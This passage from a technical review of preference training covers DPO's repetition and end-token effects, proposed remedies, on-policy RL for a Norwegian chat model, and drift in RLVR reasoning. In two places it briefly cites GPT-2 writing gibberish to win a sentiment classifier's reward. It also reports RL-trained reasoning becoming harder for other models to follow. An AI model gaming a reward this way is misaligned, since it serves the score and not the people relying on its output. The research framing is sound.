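DPO made the model much less sycophantic but also more repetitive. Average reply length rose from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the share of four-token runs that repeated an earlier run rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. Replies with at least 30 tokens rose from 4 to 19. If the other 163 replies had kept the old average length, those 19 would have averaged about 88 tokens, so a few very long replies could account for the whole increase in average length. In one example, the child claims that excavators have wings. The DPO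 model corrects the mistake, then repeatedly asks what type of machine it is.

The problem wasn't limited to difficult prompts. On ordinary therapy dialogues, repetition rose from 0.6% to 4.3%.

Lai and colleagues measured the tendency to stop by giving each model a dialogue followed by a complete reference reply, then recording the probability of the end token. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than before. When the models continued for 16 more tokens, the DPO model's end-token probability remained low, and it stayed at or below 0.3 in more dialogues than it had before DPO.

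Even a moderate fall in this probability can lengthen the output. If the probability of stopping after each sentence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the average number of surplus sentences rises from 0.11 to 1. With greedy decoding, the model stops only when the end token is the most likely token, so a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 could make it continue every time. Repeating a sentence once also makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

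The end-token measurements are a correlation, since the same DPO model had both the lower probabilities and the loops. A more direct test comes from changing the loss. Lai and colleagues' own method, TD-DPO, splits each pair into the tokens that the two answers share and the tokens that differ. In the rejected answer, it doubles the weight of the differing tokens and halves the weight of the shared ones. They compared it with several other weightings:

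| Version | Weight of shared tokens in preferred answer | Weight of shared tokens in rejected answer | Mean length (tokens) | Repeated four-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-DPO | 1 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.33% |
| Shared tokens ignored | 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 0.45% |
| Both answers reweighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| Only the preferred answer reweighted | 0.5 | 1 | 17.2 | 5.28% |

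Ignoring the shared tokens reduced repetition from 4.13% to 0.45%, which is good evidence that training on them caused most of it. Repetition was highest when the downward push on shared tokens was stronger than the upward push, and lowest when the upward push was stronger. The preferred and rejected answers both finish with the end token, so it probably counts as shared. If so, TD-DPO gives it a net upward push, which would explain why the TD-DPO model stopped about as readily as the model before preference training.

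The lengths of the training replies may also have contributed. Preferred replies averaged 16.3 characters and rejected ones 12.8, so DPO often trained the model to make the end token less likely after a short reply. When GPT-4.1 rewrote replies freely, the preferred ones were 50% longer than the rejected ones, and repetition after DPO was slightly higher, at 4.57%. This is only weak evidence that length matters, because the difference is small and the two sets of pairs also differed in how much wording the preferred and rejected replies shared.

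All of this comes from one narrow task with very short replies and fewer than a thousand training pairs. A larger and more varied dataset might give the model a more balanced signal about when to stop.

### When a fall in likelihood helps

Likelihood displacement doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO. These answers then resemble samples from the reference model, for which the average log-ratio is

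E[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

This average falls below zero whenever the trained model differs from the reference model, so any change, good or bad, causes some displacement. However, the resemblance is only approximate, and the formula does not explain why an individual answer would become 22,000 times less likely.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether a model performs better if training keeps the probability of the preferred answers high. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, trying six settings of each method. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other chat models on 433 prompts.

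The best models had neither the highest likelihood for preferred answers nor the widest gap between preferred and rejected ones. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the relationship with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Models with high likelihood recalled facts better, while those with slightly lower likelihood produced more varied output and did better on new prompts. With DPO and IPO, models with very wide gaps performed worse, especially after about 1,000 steps.

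Shi and colleagues also found no obvious correlation between the likelihood of the preferred answers and the length of the model's output, which makes it doubtful that displacement alone causes text to run on. A model can give many ordinary words a lower probability and still stop on time, as long as the end token keeps its probability.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs to distinguish a harmful fall in the probability of preferred answers from a useful one. One is a drop in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens while that probability is falling. Suppose the token from the preferred answer has a probability of 70% and two alternatives have 20% and 10%. The entropy is 1.16 bits. If training changes these to 40%, 40% and 20%, entropy rises to 1.52 bits and the output becomes more varied. If training continues until the preferred token has 5% and the alternatives have 90%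 and 5%, entropy falls to 0.57 bits because most of the probability is now on a different token. Shi and colleagues consider a rise in entropy followed by a fall a particularly strong warning sign.

The other warning sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens. This indicates a flatter distribution, with more probability on unlikely tokens, and the model may produce random words or switch languages mid-answer. It is useful to monitor entropy as well, because falling entropy can accompany the opposite problem, the sharpening that Ren and Sutherland measured.

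In Shi and colleagues' experiments, both signs reliably accompanied declining performance, as measured by a reward model's preference, which covers much more than fluency. Neither sign was a test for loops, and a model that repeats a sentence because its end token has become too unlikely might show little change in the average over all tokens.

### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest remedy is to reward the model directly for keeping the preferred answer likely:

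L = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

In the opening example, the preferred answer's fall from −20 to −30 nats adds 10λ to this loss, while the DPO part drops by 0.38. The change would therefore raise the total loss for any λ above 0.038. Some implementations average the log-probability over tokens instead of summing it. For a 40-token answer, that would raise the threshold to about 1.5, so λ values, like β values, can't be compared directly across implementations.

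Shi and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron, two model families from 2024, both added such a term to preserve the desired formatting and keep the log-probability of preferred answers from dropping. The term also raises the probability of the end token after each preferred answer, which should help the model stop. But Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a large λ could hurt, since the models that gave preferred answers the highest probability weren't the best.

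Lai and colleagues compared several remedies on the therapy dialogues. CPO and ORPO combine a preference loss with a likelihood term. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length and sets a target margin between the two answers. OTPO, like TD-DPO, weights individual tokens, but gives more weight to parts of the two answers that are similar in meaning.

| Method | Mean length (tokens) | Replies of 30 tokens or more, out of 182 | Repeated four-token runs | Replies without sycophancy |
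|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5 | 4 | 0.98% | 58.2% |
| DPO | 17.8 | 19 | 4.13% | 86.8% |
| CPO | 8.8 | 3 | 0.26% | 80.8% |
| ORPO | 9.5 | 4 | 0.50% | 70.3% |
| SimPO | 7.9 | 2 | 0.36% | 77.5% |
| OTPO | 16.0 | 18 | 1.93% | 90.1% |
| TD-DPO | 7.8 | 1 | 0.33% | 92.3% |

Both methods with a likelihood term kept repetition below its level before preference training, but they reduced sycophancy less than DPO did. They also differ from DPO in other ways (ORPO, for example, uses no reference model), so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood term. A run of ordinary DPO with only that term added would show its effect more clearly.

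### Weighting tokens

TD-DPO did best on sycophancy and had one of the lowest repetition rates. OTPO was nearly as good on sycophancy, but its replies ran long almost as often as DPO's. So token weighting alone doesn't prevent loops, and it matters which tokens are weighted. OTPO emphasises matching passages, which may have kept the pressure on shared wording that TD-DPO relieves.

TD-DPO suits pairs that differ by a few words. On these dialogues, when GPT-4.1 was not instructed to change as little as possible, TD-DPO's share of replies free of sycophancy fell from 92.3% to 87.9%, although repetition stayed low at 0.45%. In most preference datasets, two separate answers to a question share few long passages, so TD-DPO would treat nearly every token as different and mostly double the weight on the rejected answer.

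### Replacing the KL divergence

Other remedies change the divergence used to derive the loss. Audrey Huang and colleagues introduced chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The DPO loss compares log t for the two answers, where t is again an answer's probability relative to the reference model. The χPO loss compares t + log t instead.

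χPO's penalty is much harsher than the KL penalty on text that has become far more likely than it was under the reference model. Before multiplication by β, the KL penalty on a string that is 22,000 times more likely is 10 points per unit of probability, and χPO's is about 11,000. In the objective, this should strongly deter gibberish. The protection is less certain in the loss, which uses only the two recorded answers. In the opening example, t is e⁻¹⁰ for the preferred answer and e⁻²⁰ for the rejected one. Both are so close to zero that the χPO loss is 0.31, the same as DPO's.

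Pipano and colleagues designed SquaredPO to resist displacement more strongly. It compares answers by (log t)/t, which in effect gives each answer its own β that rises as the answer loses probability. If the preferred answer's probability doesn't change, DPO with β = 0.1 reaches a loss of 0.31 when the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats. SquaredPO reaches the same loss after a fall of only about 1.7 nats, so the pressure to lower the rejected answer fades much sooner. SquaredPO also pushes a preferred answer back up more strongly when it loses probability.

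In the Llama 3 experiment, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with those of the model before preference training:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

χPO avoided most of DPO's decline and SquaredPO avoided all of it. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later one. But none of the methods improved much on the starting model at any point, so the experiment tells us more about avoiding damage than about learning preferences. After a single epoch, the usual length of a DPO run, the three were nearly level here and on two chat benchmarks. Pipano and colleagues measured likelihoods and general quality, so it remains unclear whether either method prevents loops.

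### Gentler treatment of rejected answers

Much of the problem comes from lowering the probability of text that is already unlikely, so some researchers change how training treats the rejected answers. Yan and colleagues gave these answers a separate, lower β. On a poem-writing task, they kept β at 0.1 for preferred answers and lowered it for rejected ones, but going below about 0.08 no longer helped consistently. As the β for rejected answers approaches zero, those answers drop out of the loss, and the method becomes more like supervised training on the preferred answers.

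Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to run supervised training on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO no longer lowers the probability of text the model would hardly ever write. The model's most likely tokens then gained probability more slowly during DPO, and the other answers lost it more slowly.

Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary supervised training, winning 47% of comparisons. After both had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The judges were again rating general quality. Sampling the rejected answers from the model itself serves the same purpose, because those answers are then already likely before DPO begins.

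## Training on the model's own text: Norwegian chat and reasoning traces

PPO and RLOO train on-policy, which means that every training answer comes from the model itself. Off-policy training uses text from another writer or from an older version of the model, as DPO normally does with its fixed set of pairs. Two recent studies trained on-policy with very different rewards, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a Norwegian chat model stayed fluent throughout training. In the other, two of three small models learned to write arithmetic solutions that were harder for other models to follow.

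### A Norwegian model with an AI judge

Norwegian has about 5 million speakers and no hand-written datasets for teaching a model to chat. Developers usually fill such gaps by machine-translating English datasets, which leaves traces of English in the wording. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tried to avoid this by never training on translated answers.

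They started with NorMistral 11B, a model with extra training on Norwegian text, and fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations so that it learned to respond to prompts. From there they trained two models on the same translated prompts:

- The supervised model learned to reproduce about 10,000 answers that a large translation model had turned into Norwegian.
- The reinforcement learning model wrote eight answers to each prompt. Mistral Nemo, an English-focused chat model, scored each one from 1 to 10, with an English reference answer as a guide. As in RLOO, training favoured answers that scored better than the others in their group.

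The reinforcement learning included a KL penalty with β = 0.01. Samuel and colleagues never varied β, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed. They also didn't compare the results with DPO or any other off-policy preference method.

Five native speakers then compared the models' answers to 100 prompts. They judged only the language, looking for grammar mistakes, awkward or repetitive phrasing, and expressions that read like literal translations from English. With ties counted as half a win, the reinforcement learning model won 67.5% of comparisons with the supervised model and 91.8% with Mistral Nemo, its judge during training. The supervised model won 87.5% against Mistral Nemo.

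The annotators rated about a third of the pairs from the two Norwegian models as equally fluent. If there were no other ties, they rated the reinforcement learning model's answer as more fluent in about 51 of the 100 pairs and less fluent in about 16. Both models wrote well, and the difference came mostly from occasional English-sounding phrases in the supervised model's answers. For example, one of its descriptions of the Eurovision Song Contest used a preposition in "on one night in May" that is correct in English but ungrammatical in Norwegian.

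### Fluency every 25 steps

To track fluency during training, Samuel and colleagues built an automatic scorer by training NorMistral as a Bradley–Terry reward model on pairs of texts that differed in fluency. Some pairs were language learners' essays and their corrections. Others were good Norwegian sentences and the same sentences after machine translation into English and back. Where the annotators agreed on which answer was more fluent, the scorer rated that answer higher 85.5% of the time. Individual annotators matched the consensus 83.2% of the time.

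The scores are percentages, but their absolute level means little because a Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores. Before conversion to percentages, the reinforcement learning model averaged 2.47 and the supervised model 1.94. Since σ(2.47 − 1.94) ≈ 0.63, these averages imply that the reinforcement learning model would win about 63% of comparisons, close to the native speakers' 67.5%.

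In a longer run with a larger judge, Mistral Large, fluency started at 87.5%, rose during the first 50 steps and then stayed near 93% until the end of the chart, when the model had answered about 60,000 prompts. After the English fine-tuning, the model sometimes answered Norwegian prompts in English, which lowered its starting score, so the early rise doesn't mean that its Norwegian improved. The supervised model also learned to answer in Norwegian, but its fluency fell below the starting value.

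The stable score is good evidence that the model's grammar and idiom did not deteriorate. It is weaker evidence about loops, because the scorer's training pairs contained learners' mistakes and translation errors, not repetitive text. The scorer was also built from the same base model as the two models it compared, so it may give higher scores to wording that NorMistral is already likely to produce.

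The only loop in the printed samples comes from before the reinforcement learning. When asked to describe Eurovision, the starting model answered in English and ended by repeating a sentence about countries showing support for one another. None of the four printed answers from later in training repeats itself this way.

### Exposure to translated text

Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges. The judges' fluency scores ranged from 39.0% to 84.2%, yet every resulting model scored between 92.1% and 94.2%, and the correlation between judge and model fluency was 0.07. The model receives only a score from the judge, so it cannot copy the judge's bad Norwegian.

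Translated text did more harm. Initial fine-tuning on Norwegian translations of the 1,000 English conversations led to a score of 91.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 94.2% for the English originals. The on-policy training didn't repair the damage, and the KL penalty may even have helped to preserve it, since the slightly damaged model was the reference model.

Translation quality also affected fluency. Supervised training on the best translator's output gave a fluency score of 85.7%, compared with 68.2% for the output of a much smaller translator. This suggests that the supervised model lost fluency because its training text was unnatural, rather than because the text came from outside the model. Supervised training on answers by native Norwegian writers might not have reduced fluency. No such dataset existed, so the experiment can't separate the effects of off-policy text and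 unnatural text.

### Why a model's own text may keep it fluent

On-policy training can reinforce a phrase only after the model has written it. Suppose an unnatural phrase appears in one in a million of the Norwegian model's answers. The long training run produced about 480,000 answers (60,000 prompts with eight answers each), so the phrase would probably never appear. Supervised training, by contrast, makes the phrase more likely every time it occurs in the dataset, and its updates are largest for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

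*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument for rewards that are 1 for success and 0 for failure. Discarding the failures from all the answers a model might give leaves the distribution with the lowest KL divergence from the original model among those that always succeed. If the model succeeded a quarter of the time, the divergence is log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The successful answers keep their relative frequencies, so if 99% of them were fluent before, 99% are fluent afterwards.

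Shenfeld and colleagues prove that on-policy training ends at this distribution even without a KL penalty, but the proof requires conditions that real language models don't generally meet. In the simplest case, where each whole answer has its own adjustable score, ordinary gradient steps favour whichever successful answer is already more common. This reduces variety but should usually favour natural wording.

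Their experiments support the general idea. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions with four methods. The two on-policy methods, run without a KL penalty, matched the accuracy of the off-policy methods with much less drift. One off-policy method, SimPO, is a relative of DPO and behaved much like supervised training. This is one of the closest available comparisons of on-policy training with an off-policy preference loss, but they measured drift and accuracy on other tasks, not fluency.

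In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the KL penalty explains why reinforcement learning does so little damage to a model's other abilities. Models trained with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it did about equally well, except for Llama models on one instruction-following task. If fluency behaves like other abilities, the penalty may have had little effect on it in the Norwegian experiment.

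The same study suggests that the text has to come from a recent version of the model. Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled answers once from the starting model and used the correct ones for supervised training, but the model still lost much of its ability on other tasks. Collecting new samples at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented the loss. In the Norwegian experiment, the answers came from a version of the model at most three updates old.

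Training on recent samples doesn't guarantee fluency either. GPT-2 was also training on its own text in 2019 when it learned to write gibberish that a sentiment classifier rewarded. On-policy training makes strange text appear more slowly, but can't prevent it if the reward consistently favours it.

### Rewarding only the final answer

The Norwegian judge scored whole answers, but many developers of reasoning models use a program that checks only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is not RLHF, because its reward uses no human feedback, so its results can only suggest how fluency might fail under RLHF.

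Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, investigated when RLVR makes a model's reasoning unlike human language. They set aside failures such as repeating one token to please a sentiment classifier, and concentrated on wording that is unusual but internally consistent. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[KL(P_human(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))]

where P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt x, and the average runs over prompts. Nobody can calculate P_human, but it is useful for proofs.

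This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the KL penalty in RLHF. It averages over text that people write, so it is large when a model stops writing things people would write. If people use two styles equally often, and a model writes perfectly in one but gives the other a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its language drift is about 49 nats, although everything it writes is fluent. If another model writes gibberish 10% of the time and otherwise matches people exactly, its drift is only about 0.11 nats. Language drift in this sense is therefore a poor measure of fluency.

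### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They mix the starting model with a policy that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As that policy's share of the mixture grows, the reward never falls, because it depends only on the answer, while all other reasoning becomes less likely. When the starting model's share reaches one in a thousand, drift has increased by roughly log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

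A KL penalty of ordinary size would block this route, since the penalty for the strange reasoning would exceed the reward gained from it. But drift could still grow without limit under their definition, even if the model's prose stayed the same. The model could keep lowering the probability of one wrong answer that people sometimes give, which would raise the reward and add only a tiny KL penalty.

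Their theorem about supervised training limits how far the model can drift from human language. The training data are a fixed distance from human language, and the proof assumes that training never takes the model further from the data. But the limit, though finite, could be enormous for texts of several hundred tokens, because it depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the training data. The Norwegian experiment shows that such a limit doesn't guarantee fluency, since the supervised model was the one that lost it.

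By the remaining theorem, loosening any cap on drift allows a higher expected reward. The best possible policy always gives the same answer to a given question, but people sometimes give other answers, so its drift from human behaviour is infinite.

The theorem does not prove that accurate models must reason in strange language. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time. A model that reasons in exactly the same words but answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a drift of only 0.88 nats, all of it from the answers. Sullivan and Koller accept this possibility, but argue that if the same reasoning now leads to a different answer, its meaning must have changed. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how steep the trade-off is, and they haven't tested it experimentally.

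None of this predicts what an actual training run will do. Sullivan and Koller point out that a supervised run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task, and they cite *RL's Razor* as a reason to expect little drift when a model can already do the task. They hypothesise that drift appears on new tasks, because a model that has to discover new behaviour may also pick up new wording.

### Familiar and new arithmetic

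To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either supervised training or RLVR. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and method, 30 runs in total. The task was much more familiar to Qwen2.5 than to the other two models, and Qwen2.5 could already solve most of the problems.

They couldn't measure language drift directly, so they tested how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each solution off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models then guessed the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

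The table shows each model's accuracy and the gap in how easy its reasoning was to follow. A negative gap means the RLVR model's reasoning was harder to follow than the supervised model's. Before training, the models kept generating new questions after answering, so the first column adds Sullivan and Koller's scores for first and last answers.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility gap, best versions | Legibility gap, similar accuracy |
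|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis. Llama and Gemma, which had to learn the task, became harder to follow under RLVR than under supervised training, while Qwen showed almost no difference. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. RLVR counted only the last answer, so a model that carried on to another question usually lost its reward. After DPO, by contrast, the therapy model became less likely to stop.

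The experiment doesn't establish that RLVR made the models' language worse, because Sullivan and Koller report no legibility scores for the untrained models. The supervised models learned from worked solutions supplied with the dataset, which may have made their reasoning easier to follow than before. If so, RLVR could have left the reasoning unchanged and still produced a negative gap. The task was also familiar to only one model, which differs from the other two in size and earlier training.

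How easily the answer can be guessed is only loosely related to fluency, since a well-written solution that leaves the key calculation until the end would score badly. The printed solutions from the RLVR models are mostly grammatical but stiff and repetitive. Gemma wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row, and Llama called the price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog". These faults are mild compared with GPT-2's gibberish. However, Sullivan and Koller chose the examples to illustrate unusual language, so they may not be typical.

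In another test, the readers were models of the same type, trained the same way but with different random seeds. RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models were again worse at following one another's text than the supervised versions were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run developed its own way of writing. Another possible explanation is that the supervised models could follow one another more easily because they had all imitated the same set of solutions.

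Sullivan and Koller trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and don't list a KL coefficient or say whether they used a KL penalty. Many recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out, so these runs may have had none. If so, the results don't show whether a penalty would have kept the reasoning easier to follow.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The change was more obvious in a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with RLVR. Sullivan and Koller report that its developers found its reasoning hard to read and that it switched between English and Chinese. Adding a language term to the reward made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

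Sullivan and Koller regard this drawback as consistent with their theorem about capping drift. They caution that bilingual people often mix languages, so the mixing may not count as drift from human language. Mixing can still make the reasoning harder to follow for a reader who knows only one of the languages, even if every phrase is fluent.

A language reward doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model in which rewarding only correct answers reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a language term to the reward restored consistency without reducing accuracy. The drop in accuracy in DeepSeek's case may therefore depend on the model, the task or the reward's design.

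### Whether the reward depends on wording

Both studies trained on text that the model had just written, so on-policy training can't explain why their results differ. Their rewards are a more promising explanation. The reward in the arithmetic experiment depended only on the final answer, however badly the solution was written, while wording could change the score in the Norwegian experiment.

Samuel and colleagues state in the published version of their paper (2026) that the reward doesn't explicitly target fluency. But they come close to targeting it by instructing the judge to consider whether the text is easy to read, avoids repetition and has a length that suits the question. They also limit any English reply to a Norwegian prompt to 2 points out of 10. These criteria cover several of the faults that appeared after DPO in other experiments.

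Wording affects the outcome most clearly through the choice of language. The Norwegian model, trained with a reward that heavily penalised English, stopped answering in English within about 50 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with a reward for correct answers, mixed languages, and adding a language term to the reward reduced the mixing.

The evidence on grammar and style is less clear. If the judges' opinions of readability had kept the Norwegian model fluent, judges who understood Norwegian better should have produced more fluent models. Samuel and colleagues found no clear relationship, although all eight judges understood Norwegian fairly well, scoring between 86% and 92% on a reading test. The two studies also differ in model size, task, KL penalty and method of measurement, any of which could explain part of the contrast.

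A variation on the Norwegian experiment could test whether the judge's attention to wording keeps the model fluent. If a program translated each answer into English before the judge scored it, most faults in the Norwegian would no longer affect the reward. If the model stayed fluent anyway, on-policy training or the KL penalty would be a better explanation.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains reasoning models alongside a weaker model with fixed weights, which can take over partway through an answer. The reward depends only on whether the result is correct, but reasoning that the weaker model can't follow is more likely to lead to a wrong result. Models trained this way stayed closer to the weaker model's choice of words than models trained with ordinary GRPO did. This suggests that rewarding only correctness can still limit changes in wording, though having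 a similar vocabulary to another model isn't the same as being fluent.

A reward that depends on wording can also damage fluency, as the 2019 sentiment classifier did. The risk depends on whether the reward falls when the text gets worse.

### On-policy DPO

DPO can also train on recent text from the model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data for DPO as pairs of answers from the model being trained or a recent version of it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that the loss works without changes wherever the answers come from.

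*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The current model writes two answers to each prompt, the small reward model PairRM picks the better one, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs at β = 0.01. Each round uses the model from the start of that round as its reference. The procedure keeps the data recent, but β limits drift only within a round, and nothing keeps later rounds close to the original model.

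On-policy pairs should help against loops, because they can include the loops the model has begun to write. If 10% of the model's answers loop after one round, and it writes two answers to each prompt independently, 18% of the next round's pairs will contain one looping answer and one normal answer (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the judge rejects the looping answers, training on these pairs will teach the model to avoid loops. With a fixed dataset, the loops never appear among the rejected answers, so nothing in the loss directly lowers their probability. But a judge that prefers long answers might favour the loops, and each round could then make the problem worse.

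*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that on-policy versions of DPO often perform better than off-policy ones, and it also links repetition after off-policy DPO to the squeezing effect. Performance covers more than fluency, however, and no one seems to have published a direct comparison of fluency under the two versions.

An earlier experiment suggests that self-written pairs aren't enough if they come only from the starting model. BLOOMZ-mt wrote both translations in all its Chinese–English training pairs, but after DPO at β = 0.1 its output was repetitive and three times too long. The pairs stayed the same throughout training, so once the model began to write overlong translations, it received no new examples that could correct it. Repeating the experiment with new translations every few hundred updates, and counting the repetitions, would show whether recent data prevents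 the failure.
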